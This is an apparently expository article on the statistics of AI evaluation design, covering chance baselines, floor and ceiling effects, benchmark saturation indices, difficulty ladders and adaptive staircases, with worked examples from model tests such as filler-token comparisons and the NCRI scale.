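When there are few items, failing this test is weak evidence that a model is guessing. A model with a true success rate of 20%, twice the chance level, gets five or more of 20 items right only 37% of the time.

A model can also beat chance without understanding the questions if one option is correct more often than the others. If B is correct on 40% of four-option items, a model that always picks B scores 40%. The evaluator should shuffle the options or use the score from always picking the most common answer as the floor.

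Testing each condition against chance does not show whether the conditions differ from each other. In the earlier example, the score was 56 out of 200 without a tool and 62 with it, and beating chance requires 61. Only the score with the tool beats chance, but the difference between the two scores could easily be noise.

### Success rates item by item

An average in the middle of the scale can also hide floor and ceiling effects. UK AISI notes that average pass rates, used alone, can obscure important nuances. Suppose half the items on a 200-item test are five log-odds units below a model's ability and the other half are five units above it. The model solves 99.3% of the easy half and 0.7% of the hard half, for an average of 50%. A tool that raises the model's ability by one unit then adds fewer than two correct answers. The same tool would add about 46 if the model had a 50% chance of solving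 each item.

The evaluator can detect this by running each item several times and plotting the success rates. If most items cluster at 0% and 100%, little of the test is sensitive to a change in ability. Even two runs per item are enough to estimate the average information per item. Two independent runs of an item with success rate p differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the item's information, so the estimate is half the share of items on which the runs differ. In the example above, the runs would differ on about 1.3% of the items, compared with 50% if every item had a success rate of 50%.

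Running each item repeatedly works poorly for models that give nearly the same answer every time. GPT-6 Astra's answers hardly varied in the tests without reasoning, so repeated runs would have put almost every item at 0% or 100%, including items that the model only just failed and could pass with a small improvement. Rewording the questions, or comparing several models of similar ability, gives a better idea of which items those are.

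Item-level results can also help identify flawed answer keys. Wang and colleagues use infit, a standard statistic that compares how much the answers to an item deviate from the success curve with how much they should deviate by chance. Values between 0.5 and 1.5 count as normal. An item that strong models fail and weak models pass can fall outside this range, possibly because its answer key is wrong.

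### The dynamic-range check

A quicker summary of the item rates is their dynamic range, the spread between the hard items and the easy ones. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* calculates it as follows:

dynamic range = 90th percentile − 10th percentile of the chance-corrected item success rates

A benchmark with a dynamic range below 0.3 counts as saturated. The evaluators fitted a curve of the model's success against the time a person needs for each task, to estimate how long a task, in human time, the model could do without written reasoning. Fitting this curve requires both items the model solves and items it fails.

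The 10% to 90% band applies to the average accuracy in each condition, while the dynamic range describes how the items differ from one another. The next table shows five invented tests. For each, it gives the gain from one log-odds unit of ability, which measures how well the test would reveal a difference.

| Success rates of the items | Average accuracy | Dynamic range | Gain in percentage points |
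|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 50% | 0 | 23.1 |
| A fifth each at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 16.5 |
| Half at 0.7%, half at 99.3% | 50% | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 12% at 60%, the rest at 0.7% | 7.8% | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| All at 97% | 97% | 0 | 1.9 |

The test with every item at 50% is the best of the five for comparing two conditions, but it fails the dynamic-range check. The worst is the test split between very easy and very hard items, which passes both checks. Neither check is enough on its own for a comparison. The average of p(1 − p) over the items better indicates how much a condition can change the score.

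In the Astra tests, however, the two checks gave almost the same verdicts. Thirteen of the 37 benchmarks failed the dynamic-range check, all with raw accuracies of 92% or more, and none at 89% or below failed it. This happened because the evaluators took only one answer per question, so each item's rate was either right or wrong. When more than 90% of the answers are right, the 10th and 90th percentiles both fall on right answers, and the dynamic range is zero. When between 10% and 90% are right, one percentile falls on a wrong answer and the other on a right one, so the range is at least 1. The agreement therefore follows from arithmetic and does not independently support the band. Any cut-off between 0 and 1 would have given the same verdicts as the 0.3 used.

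For other models, the evaluators took eight answers per question. The cut-off matters more for these models, but chance also inflates the spread of their observed success rates. If every item had a true success rate of 50%, the observed rates over eight answers would typically run from 25% at the 10th percentile to 75% at the 90th, giving a dynamic range of 0.5 when the true value is zero.

Another eight benchmarks passed the check, but their estimated task lengths were too uncertain to use, with intervals spanning more than a factor of 100, so the evaluators set those aside as well. One of them was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which Astra scored 89%.

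### Saturation on leaderboards

A leaderboard usually lists one score per model and no item-level results. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a saturation index that needs only the scores of the top five models and the number of items. It starts with the gap between the first model's score s₁ and the fifth model's score s₅, and divides it by an estimate of its standard error:

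R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of items and α is a setting between 0 and 1, normally 0.5. The index is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 up to 0.9 high and values of 0.9 or more very high.

Suppose the top model scores 95% on 1,000 items and the fifth scores 93%. With α = 0.5, the formula treats the test as if it had about 32 items (the square root of 1,000). The standard error is then √[(0.0475 + 0.0651) / 31.6], or 0.060. R is 0.02 / 0.060, about 0.34, and the index is about 0.89, at the upper end of the high range.

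The index uses a reduced number of items because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full number the largest ones would almost never count as saturated. But the result depends largely on the size of the reduction. With α = 1, which gives the ordinary standard error for independent scores, the same 95% and 93% produce an index of 0.03. With α = 0, which ignores the number of items, the index is almost 1.

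Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity on their 60 benchmarks. The order of the benchmarks was fairly stable, with a rank correlation with the standard setting of 0.88 for α = 0 and 0.92 for α = 1. But only 23.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories with α = 0, and 18.3% with α = 1, although most moved only to a neighbouring category. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% in the same category. The index is therefore more useful for finding the most saturated benchmarks in a collection than for declaring any one of them saturated.

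The study's main finding needs the same caution. At the standard settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share rose from 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. In a joint analysis of several properties, age and the number of items had the most consistent associations with saturation. The association with the number of items is partly built into the index, since more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index value. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, though only four of the benchmarks were private.

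A high index also does not mean that the models have reached the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, in which the top models are indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable score, from stagnation, in which they are indistinguishable but may be far below it. The index cannot separate the two because it uses the best score so far in place of the highest attainable score. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, has an index of 0.92 with top scores between 98.2% and 99.2%, which looks like saturation. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%. Better models may still score higher on LiveBench, unless flawed items keep all models near 79%.

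Stagnation well below the ceiling can be hard to distinguish from a ceiling lowered by defective tasks, as Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings* found that 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring ranks were essentially noise, and the agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%. If the 28 defective tasks that Buchanan and colleagues found had all been unsolvable, the ceiling would have been about 69%, just above these scores. Scores rose by up to 12 points after the repairs, which suggests that the defects had held them down. But the gains did not close the gap to 100%, so at least some of it reflected real limits in the agents' abilities.

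Noise between runs adds to the problem when a leaderboard reports a single run for each model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems and found that the same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. A gap of two or three points between top models may therefore disappear when someone repeats the evaluation.

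The saturation index is of limited use for comparing two conditions of one model. A benchmark on which the best models all score 95% can still show whether a tool helps a model that scores 50%, and a small model may score at the floor on a benchmark that separates the best models well.

### An example with filler tokens

The Astra tests include a comparison in which some tasks were at the ceiling and others were not. The evaluators measured whether filler tokens help a model that has to answer at once. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or a number.) The model received either the question alone or the question followed by a meaningless count (1, 2, 3 and so on), which gave it more text to process before answering but no more information. The evaluators confirmed that the model produced no hidden reasoning in either condition. They used the same questions in both and calculated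 95% intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples of questions from the results. The table shows the results with 500 filler tokens.

| Task | Accuracy without filler | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Causal reasoning | 99.9% | +0.1 | 0.0 to +0.2 |
| Sally-Anne (reasoning about beliefs) | 99.0% | −0.2 | −0.6 to +0.2 |
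| Scheming (numeric) | 92.5% | −3.8 | −11.3 to +3.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.4% | +3.7 | +1.1 to +6.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +12.4 | +10.0 to +14.6 |
| Monitor poisoning | 52.8% | 0.0 | −8.3 to +8.3 |
| Hash | 20.4% | +3.7 | +2.5 to +4.9 |

Filler tokens clearly improved scores on competition mathematics. The gain grew from 2.1 points with 10 tokens to 6.5 with 50 and 9.5 with 100, then levelled off at around 12. Such a steady rise is hard to attribute to chance.

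On N-hop lookup, which requires the model to follow a chain of up to ten look-ups, accuracy did not change at any length of filler. The model answered all 1,000 questions correctly with and without filler, so every bootstrap sample also had two perfect scores, and the interval ran from 0.0 to 0.0. Because this interval is a product of the ceiling, it doesn't rule out an effect. By the bound for 1,000 attempts, the true error rate without filler could be as high as 0.3%, so filler tokens could raise accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The result shows that filler tokens did little harm, since accuracy could have fallen far below 100%, but it doesn't show whether they help with look-ups.

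A task with high scores can still show a loss. On the numeric scheming task, for example, accuracy fell by 14.2 points with 10 filler tokens (interval −21.7 to −6.6), though the loss was smaller and no longer clear with 500 filler tokens.

N-hop lookup and competition mathematics may have given such different results partly because the tasks differ in kind, and not only because of the ceiling. Extra text may help a model with the intermediate steps of a calculation but not with a chain of look-ups. The other tasks suggest that room to improve is not enough to produce a large gain. Hash, at 20.4%, had far more room than competition mathematics but rose by only 3.7 points. GPQA Diamond rose by the same number of points from a much higher start, which is about twice the gain in log-odds. Monitor poisoning was in the middle of the scale and showed no change, but it had only 36 questions, so an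 effect of several points could have gone undetected.

Separating the two explanations would take a harder version of the same task. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 63% on N-hop lookup, far from both the floor and the ceiling. If the evaluators lengthened the chain until Astra also made a fair number of mistakes, any benefit from filler tokens could raise its score measurably.

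## How to set task difficulty with a pilot run

Lengthening the look-up chain until Astra makes mistakes is one case of a general method. An evaluator makes a task at several levels of difficulty, tries a few items at each level, and picks the one that best suits both conditions. The levels together are called a difficulty ladder, each level is a rung, and the small trial is a pilot run.

### The procedure

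1. State the smallest difference that matters, preferably in log-odds units.
2. Build a task with one adjustable source of difficulty, such as the number of steps, and keep everything else the same.
3. Run both conditions on about five rungs, from one that the weaker condition nearly always passes to one that the stronger condition usually fails.
4. Fit the success curve to the results.
5. Choose the level at which the two accuracies lie on either side of 50%, and freeze it together with the prompts, the time limits and the grading.
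6. Generate new items at that level and measure both conditions on them.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a tool improves a model's arithmetic by at least one log-odds unit. The task is a chain of calculations in which each step uses the previous result, and guessing almost never works. The pilot has 20 items per rung in each condition. The results below are invented, and the fitted values come from the success curve.

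| Steps | Right without the tool | Right with the tool | Fitted accuracy without | Fitted accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 74% | 90% |
| 6 | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 47% | 74% |
| 7 | not run | not run | 33% | 62% |
| 8 | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 21% | 47% |
| 10 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 8% | 22% |

The fit assumes that each extra step adds the same difficulty, here about 0.6 log-odds units, and that the tool helps equally at every length, here by about 1.2 units. The two conditions are equally far from 50% at 6.8 steps, so the evaluator chooses seven, a length that was not in the pilot. With independent groups, detecting a one-unit improvement takes about 63 items per condition at seven steps, compared with about 148 at ten.

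Psychologists have long chosen levels in much the same way when testing hearing and vision. In *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, Levitt (1971) gives a rule of thumb that fixed levels should cover roughly the range from 10% to 90% success, and finding that range often takes a preliminary experiment. These numbers match the measurable band, but Levitt's range is for placing several levels to draw the whole curve, whereas the band is where the accuracies of two conditions should fall at a single level.

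The best difficulty levels for a pilot depend on what the evaluator doesn't yet know. Items with a success rate near 50% are best for locating the middle of the curve, but they reveal little about its steepness. As a compromise, Levitt suggests using items with success rates of about 16% and 84%, each of which provides roughly 70% of the maximum possible information about both the middle and the steepness.

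### How far to trust a small pilot

An accuracy of 50% on 20 items has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so a model that gets ten right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere between 28% and 72%. Drawing a full curve precisely takes far more data. *Psychophysical measurements in children* suggests that it may take more than 100 trials at each of at least five levels.

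A pilot only has to find a difficulty level inside the band. Fitting one curve to all the rungs makes better use of the items. At seven steps in the example, the 95% intervals are about 22% to 45% without the tool and about 49% to 73% with it, both inside the band. The same pilot estimates the tool's benefit at between 0.5 and 1.9 units, a range too wide to report as a result.

Counting the pilot items in the final result can create an apparent difference between conditions where none exists. Suppose the tool has no effect and the model scores about 50% on all five rungs. With 20 items per condition, the gap between the conditions on each rung has a standard error of about 16 points, and the largest of the five gaps averages about 18 points by chance. If the evaluator picks that rung because it looks promising and adds 60 fresh items per condition, the pilot items still raise the estimated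 benefit by nearly 5 points on average. Choosing the rung by accuracy alone reduces this bias, and measuring the final result only on fresh items removes it.

Selecting individual items is riskier. If an evaluator keeps only the items that a model failed once, the model's score on them is 0% by construction. If its true success rate on each item were 50%, it would solve about half of them on the next attempt.

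### Ways to adjust difficulty

| Method | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | A generator that also computes the right answers | Something other than the steps may cause most failures |
| Harder selected items | A large pool of items with known properties | The selected items may test a different skill |
| Degraded input | A test based on text | Repairing the input becomes part of the task |
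| Sorting existing items by measured scores | Results from several models | Chance failures make items look too hard for the models used in the sorting |

Of the ways to make a task harder, adding steps changes its nature the least, but the easiest version still has to be easy enough. In *MENTISOCULI*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) generated five kinds of visual puzzle, such as paper folding and moving blocked cars out of a car park, with one to five steps each. At five steps, every model scored at or below chance. On four of the five puzzles, all models but one failed to beat chance reliably even with a single step, so the number of steps was not the main obstacle. When the researchers described the car-park puzzle in text, two of the models did about as well as people, so much of the difficulty lay in reading the picture.

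Floor effects also make it harder to compare two conditions on such a ladder. On the car-park puzzle, a model trained to reason with internal visual representations did better than ordinary models at two and three steps. The advantage disappeared by five steps, where its accuracy was close to chance. The training may help only with short problems, or the hardest puzzles may have been too difficult for any benefit to show.

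Selecting harder items can move a test from the ceiling to the floor in one step. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked language models which of two tasks would take them longer. With randomly chosen pairs, the models were almost always right, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other and simple rules of thumb were enough. When Garikaparthi selected 26 hard pairs instead, accuracy fell to between 46% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

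The hard pairs also changed what the test measured. In 11 of them, the task with the harder label finished sooner, so a model that relied on labels would get all 11 wrong. GPT-5 got only two of these right. Another five pairs differed in duration by less than 5%, in one case 5.63 seconds against 5.69, a gap so small that the right answer may be uncertain. Pairs in which one task takes 1.2, 1.5 or 2 times as long as the other would make difficulty increase more gradually and might include a level between the two extremes.

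Degrading the input gives finer control over difficulty. *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (Bradley, 2025) describes a method, first posted in 2024, that replaces characters in a text with random ones at a chosen rate and then asks questions about the damaged text. Repeating the test at increasing rates gives a curve of scores instead of a single score. On undamaged text, many models scored so close to the ceiling that their results overlapped. At a 30% replacement rate, the scores had largely separated, and Bradley found rates of 30% to 40% the most informative.

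The comparison between GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview resembles a test of two conditions, because Bradley describes o1-preview as GPT-4o with additional reasoning before it answers. The o1-preview model was clearly ahead from a garbling rate of 30% onwards. But garbling adds two demands to the original task, reconstructing the text and answering from incomplete information, so some of o1-preview's advantage may come from repairing text.

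Bradley's choice of questions also illustrates selection bias. To exclude questions that a model could answer without the text, Bradley kept only the 1,027 out of 10,000 that both GPT-4o and a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong when they saw no text. This selected questions that these two models and a close relative of the Gemini model tended to get wrong without the text. At garbling rates of 60% and above, where little text remained, all three scored below the other models, although they had led most of them at lower rates.

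Sorting existing tasks by measured difficulty has the same weakness. *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 240 office tasks by the average score of a fixed panel of AI agents and divided them into four tiers. The panel ran on Sonnet 5. A second model, GLM 5.3, was not used in the ranking. The scores below are averages out of 100 with the same agent software.

| Tier | Sonnet 5 (used for ranking) | GLM 5.3 (held out) |
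|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84.8 | 83.4 |
| Medium | 38.9 | 53.9 |
| Hard | 15.8 | 24.4 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 10.6 |

GLM 5.3 may simply work better than Sonnet 5 with this software, which would explain part of its lead in the lower rows. With OpenCode, another agent program, it scored lower overall than Sonnet 5. Selection probably contributes too, because tasks on which Sonnet 5 happened to do badly were placed in the hardest tier and those on which it happened to do well in the easiest. An evaluator who tested a tool on the Expert tier with Sonnet 5 would start from an artificially low score, and some of the apparent gain could be the score returning to its usual level. Liu and colleagues therefore say that the tiers need testing with a held-out model.

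### Staircases and adaptive item selection

Testing a fixed set of difficulty levels uses many items far from the level the evaluator finally chooses. Adaptive methods avoid this by using each answer to set the difficulty of the next item. The simplest is the staircase, which makes the task one step harder after a success and one step easier after a failure. It settles at the difficulty where both moves are equally likely, which is where accuracy is 50%.

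Other rules settle elsewhere. If the task gets harder only after two successes in a row and easier after any failure, the chance of moving to a harder level is p², where p is the success rate. As *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a toolbox for hearing tests, derives, the staircase balances when p² = 0.5, which gives 70.7%. Requiring n successes in a row gives

p = 0.5^(1/n)

| Successes in a row before the task gets harder | Accuracy at which the staircase settles |
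|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70.7% |
| 3 | 79.4% |
| 4 | 84.1% |

These targets suit items that allow guessing. The two-success rule settles near 68%, the most informative accuracy for items with four options, and the three-success rule settles near 81%, the most informative accuracy for items with two. Reversing the two-success rule, so that the task gets easier only after two failures, gives a target of 29.3%. Levitt randomly alternated between staircases with high and low targets, which places items on both sides of the middle and makes the sequence harder for participants to predict.

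Levitt recommends starting with large changes in difficulty and making them smaller as the staircase settles. The large changes reach the target difficulty in fewer items, and the smaller ones keep later items close to it. The usual advice is to continue until the difficulty has changed direction six or eight times, then average the highest and lowest levels of the successive runs.

If each condition has its own staircase with the same rule, both settle at the same accuracy but differ in the difficulty level they reach. For example, a model might settle at six steps without a tool and eight with it. The evaluator can then choose a single level between the two for a later comparison. For short questions, running fixed rungs in parallel is usually quicker, because each move on a staircase has to wait for the previous answer. Staircases are more useful when each attempt is slow or expensive,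 as in trials with people or agent tasks that take hours.

A staircase can settle on the wrong difficulty if answers are scored differently in the pilot and the main test. Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, used four methods to find the contrast at which 69 people would detect faint circles with 70% accuracy. They then tested each chosen contrast on 100 new trials. With three of the four methods, accuracy was 84% to 85%.

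This is partly because the two classic methods measured only how often people noticed circles that were present, while half the fresh trials contained none. Someone who notices 70% of the circles and correctly rejects 98% of the empty displays has an average accuracy of 84%. A new staircase that included both kinds of trial in its calibration score produced a significantly lower contrast than the other three methods. Evaluators of AI systems should use the same grading and the same mix of items in the pilot as in the main test, and check the chosen level on a few fresh items before finalizing it.

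Adaptive item selection extends the idea to a bank of items whose difficulties are already known. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative item to give next. If guessing is not a factor, this is an item the model has an even chance of solving. The fifty-fold saving on MMLU described earlier came from choosing items in this way. When two conditions are compared, however, each receives different items, so the evaluator loses the benefit of pairing and has to trust the estimated difficulties. A safer approach is to use adaptive selection in the pilot, then choose one set of unused items with difficulties between the two estimated abilities and give it to both conditions.

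### The No-Chain-of-thought Reasoning Index

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, has applied graded rungs to 284 language models. In *nocot-bench* (Nanda, 2026), he describes the No-Chain-of-thought Reasoning Index (NCRI), which measures how well models reason when they have to answer at once. Its 20 banks of mostly generated items cover tasks such as arithmetic, sudoku and finding the shortest path. Nanda divided them into 76 rungs and fitted the success curve to all the models together, with one ability per model and one difficulty and guessing floor per rung. The score is

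NCRI = 100 + 14.43 × ability

Of the 76 rungs, 64 are sealed, meaning that every model takes them and that their fitted difficulties stay fixed within a release. They are the anchor of the scale, and 100 is the score of a model whose ability equals their average difficulty. Ten points double the odds of success on any rung. (Nanda also describes one log-odds unit as a doubling, but by his own formula a unit is 14.4 points.)

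The next table applies the curve to five rungs, using the difficulties and floors in *The NCRI domains*. The chain task is to find the result of a series of conditional steps, such as "halve it if it is even". The percentages are predictions, not observed scores.

| Rung | Difficulty | Floor | GPT-4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 1–2 operations | −3.32 | 5% | 83% | 98% | 99.9% |
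| Chain, 2–3 steps | 0.34 | 14% | 23% | 64% | 98% |
| Arithmetic, 26 operations | 3.21 | 5% | 6% | 12% | 72% |
| Chain, 6–8 steps | 4.83 | 29% | 29% | 30% | 52% |
| Chain, 12 steps | 5.33 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 30% |

None of these rungs suits all three models. An evaluator could test a tool with GPT-5.6 Sol on the short chains, but Astra would already be at the ceiling. The predictions are only a starting point for a pilot, because the curve assigns each model one ability level for all kinds of task. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, however, Astra scored 100% on arithmetic but only 31% on sudoku.

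More steps do not always make a rung harder. The arithmetic rung with 8 to 12 operations has a fitted difficulty of 3.68, higher than the rungs with 16 operations (2.84) and 26 (3.21). These rungs contain only 12 to 20 items each, so some of the difference may be noise. Long expressions may also contain shortcuts. In the published 16-operation example, one inner division gives zero, so the multiplication around it also gives zero. Each rung also needs its own measured floor. The chain rung with 6 to 8 steps has 20 possible answers, but its floor is 29% because that share of its items has the most common answer.

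The 12 unsealed rungs are harder versions of six of the banks, and Nanda ran these rungs only on the 35 strongest models. Nanda probably added them because the sealed rungs were too easy for Astra. In the previous release, Astra's ability was 4.54 log-odds units above the average sealed rung, a success rate of about 99%. According to the project's *Changelog* (2026), the 95% interval around Astra's score narrowed from 11.4 points to 8.5 after the change. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made many mistakes on the sealed rungs, stayed just under 5 points wide.

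Nanda built 24 candidate rungs and kept the 12 on which at least two models scored significantly above the floor. On each of the other 12, exactly one model did. The rule is meant to exclude rungs that reveal something about only one model, but it is lenient. On a 20-item rung with a 10% floor, a guesser has about a 4% chance of scoring significantly above the floor, so with one capable model and 34 guessers, at least one guesser would do so more than 75% of the time. The risk is probably lower in practice, because a guesser that doesn't know the most common answer will usually score below the floor. The *Changelog* acknowledges that the test doesn't correct for the number of models and therefore tends to keep rungs.

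The rule works better for ranking many models than for comparing two conditions. A rung that only one model can solve doesn't help rank the other 34, but it may be what an evaluator needs to test whether a tool helps that model.

To add the rungs, Nanda broke a promise he had made with his first public release, on 7 September 2026, never to refit the scale. He had said he would instead place new models on it by holding the difficulties fixed and finding the ability that best explains each new model's scores. Two days after the release, he refitted everything with the 12 new rungs and without two items that had failed an audit. A refit estimates all the difficulties and abilities again, so a model's score can change even though its answers have not.

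| Model | Score on 8 September | Score on 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 195.5 | 159.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 137.0 | 109.4 |
| GPT-4 | 100.1 | 73.7 |

Moving the centre of the scale from 130 to 100 lowered every score by 30 points. The refit then lowered Astra's score by about 6 more points but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by about 2 and GPT-4's by about 4. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 58.5 to 49.6 points, a change of 0.6 log-odds units, which is large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a useful tool. Nanda therefore warns that old and new scores must not appear in the same table and that no formula converts one to the other. An evaluator who wants to extend a ladder and keep its scores comparable can hold the old difficulties fixed and estimate only those of the new rungs.

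### Headroom for future models

The Astra tests show how quickly a well-chosen difficulty level can go out of date. GPT-5.5 had scored at least 98% on 4 of the suite's 37 benchmarks. About three months after the paper that introduced the suite, Astra scored that high on 10. Accuracy rose from 44% to nearly 100% on tests of causal reasoning, and from 54% to 98% on predicting the results of software tests. The evaluators gave Astra a different prompt, which may account for some of the increase.

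The suite had too few hard tasks to show where Astra's ability ended. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the fitted curve implied that Astra could do half of the tasks that take a person 2.5 hours, but the upper limit of that estimate was far longer than any task in the suite. The evaluators therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score 0% on all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* objected that Astra might well solve about half of real tasks lasting two to four hours, and that its success does not follow an S-shaped curve in task length. Harder real tasks would have made the 0% assumption unnecessary. The second objection concerns the choice of scale. Human working time may be a poor measure of difficulty across tasks as different as puzzles and computer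 commands, which is another reason to vary one source of difficulty within one task.

The headroom a task needs depends on how much the next model may improve. Going from 10% to 90% accuracy is a gain of 4.4 log-odds units, so a task on which today's model scores 50% leaves room for a gain of 2.2 units before accuracy passes 90%. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, the gain was about 0.3 units on sudoku, 1.7 on competition mathematics and more than 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. A starting score of 50% would have left enough headroom for the first two gains but not the third.

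Starting lower would waste items today, so it is better to prepare harder rungs in advance and leave them unused until they are needed. Spacing the rungs about 1.5 units apart keeps one within 0.75 units of a model's ability. Within that distance, an open question gives at least 87% of the information it would give if the model had a 50% chance of solving it. A ladder that extends four or five units above the best available model would have covered even the jump on ARC-AGI-2. Today's models would solve only 1% or 2% of the items on the top rung, so the evaluator can't use their scores to find errors in the answer key and has to check the answers independently.

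The task generator must also be able to produce harder levels for more capable models. One NCRI task asks for the final colour of a potion after a series of ingredients. The original version has ten colours and none may appear twice, so no chain can exceed nine steps, even if models could solve longer ones.

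## When easing a task for one condition pushes the other to the ceiling

Even a test with many difficulty levels may have none that suits both conditions. Both are normally tested on the same items, so making the task easier for one also makes it easier for the other. If the gap between them is large, the stronger condition reaches the ceiling before the weaker one leaves the floor.

### How far apart two conditions can be

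Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of problems without a tool and 50% with it. In log-odds, these accuracies are −2.94 and 0. Easing the task adds the same amount to both numbers, so the gap stays at 2.94. The table shows how the accuracies change as the task gets easier, and how precisely 100 items per condition would measure the gap.

| Easing in log-odds units | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Gap in percentage points | Standard error of the gap in log-odds units |
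|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 45 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 19% | 82% | 63 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 51% | 95% | 44 | 0.51 |
| 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 16 | 0.99 |

Easing the task by 1.5 units puts both conditions inside the 10% to 90% band and nearly halves the number of items needed for a given precision. Easing it by 3 units brings the weaker condition to the middle of the scale, but the stronger one rises above 90% and precision is no better than before easing. Any easing between 0.75 and 2.2 units puts both conditions inside the band.

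The largest gap that fits is the distance in log-odds between the edges of the band. If u is the upper edge and the lower edge is equally far from 50%, then

largest gap = 2 × ln(u / (1 − u))

The formula gives 2 ln 9 = 4.39 units (an odds ratio of 81) for the 10% to 90% band and 2.77 units (an odds ratio of 16) for a 20% to 80% band. It also holds for items that allow guessing, if the evaluator first corrects the accuracies for chance.

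At a gap of exactly 4.39 units, only one level of difficulty works. A smaller gap leaves a range of difficulties that work, and its width is 4.39 minus the gap, or 1.45 units in the example. Difficulty levels spaced 1.5 units apart could all fall just outside that range, so a large expected gap calls for closer spacing.

Many gaps are well below the limit. In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with and without LLMs were about 1.4 units apart. But successive models can be much further apart, as GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were on ARC-AGI-2.

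A gap above the limit is easy to detect, but its size is hard to measure. A handful of items is enough to distinguish 5% from 95%. If two tools each raise a model's score from 5% to about 99%, however, an evaluator can see that both help but will need many items to tell which helps more.

### What the limit assumes

The 4.39-unit figure assumes that all items are equally hard. If difficulty varies, two conditions can be further apart than that and both still score between 10% and 90%, but an average in that range is then a weaker guarantee against floor and ceiling effects.

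It also assumes a logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve would give a different number, but the limit would still be the distance between the points where the curve passes 10% and 90%. The practical meaning of that distance depends on the task. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked language models to count identical items in a sequence. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths equal to a tenth of the capacity. For a model that can count to 100, that is about ten items, so two conditions whose capacities differ by much more than that have no suitable length in common.

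Finally, the calculation assumes that the effect is the same at every difficulty level. A calculator, for example, helps very little with sums of one-digit numbers and a great deal with products of ten-digit ones. Easing the task then reduces the tool's real benefit, which the evaluator may mistake for a ceiling effect. Measuring both conditions at two difficulty levels where neither scores near the floor or ceiling helps to distinguish the two. If the gaps in log-odds are similar, the effect is roughly constant over that range. If they differ, the evaluator should report the benefit at each level rather than a single number.

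### Two tasks, alone and together

The trade-off becomes harder when an evaluator tests whether a model can do two tasks at once. The evaluator then has to keep four accuracies between floor and ceiling, one for each task alone and one for each task when the model does both.

In a hypothetical example, a model does an arithmetic task and a chain of look-ups, both without written reasoning. Each look-up removed from the chain makes the look-up task half a log-odds unit easier, while the arithmetic problems stay the same.

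| Look-ups in the chain | Look-ups alone | Look-ups combined | Arithmetic alone | Arithmetic combined | Loss in arithmetic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 5% | 80% | 35% | 45 |
| 9 | 82% | 19% | 80% | 55% | 25 |
| 5 | 97% | 64% | 80% | 74% | 6 |

With 12 look-ups, accuracy on the look-up task is at the floor when the model also does arithmetic. Shortening the chain to five look-ups raises that accuracy to 64%, but accuracy on the look-ups alone is then 97%, and the loss in arithmetic falls from 45 points to 6. With independent groups, detecting the loss takes about 15 arithmetic problems per condition with 12 look-ups (top row) and about 770 with five (bottom row). Only chains of eight, nine or ten look-ups keep all four accuracies in the band.

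The 6-point loss is not a ceiling effect, since 80% and 74% are both well inside the band. It is small because the chain's length determines both how hard the look-ups are and how much they burden the arithmetic. Easing a task to test a tool leaves the tool unchanged, but shortening the chain to ease the look-ups also reduces the burden whose effect the evaluator wanted to measure. Choosing different arithmetic problems cannot restore that burden.

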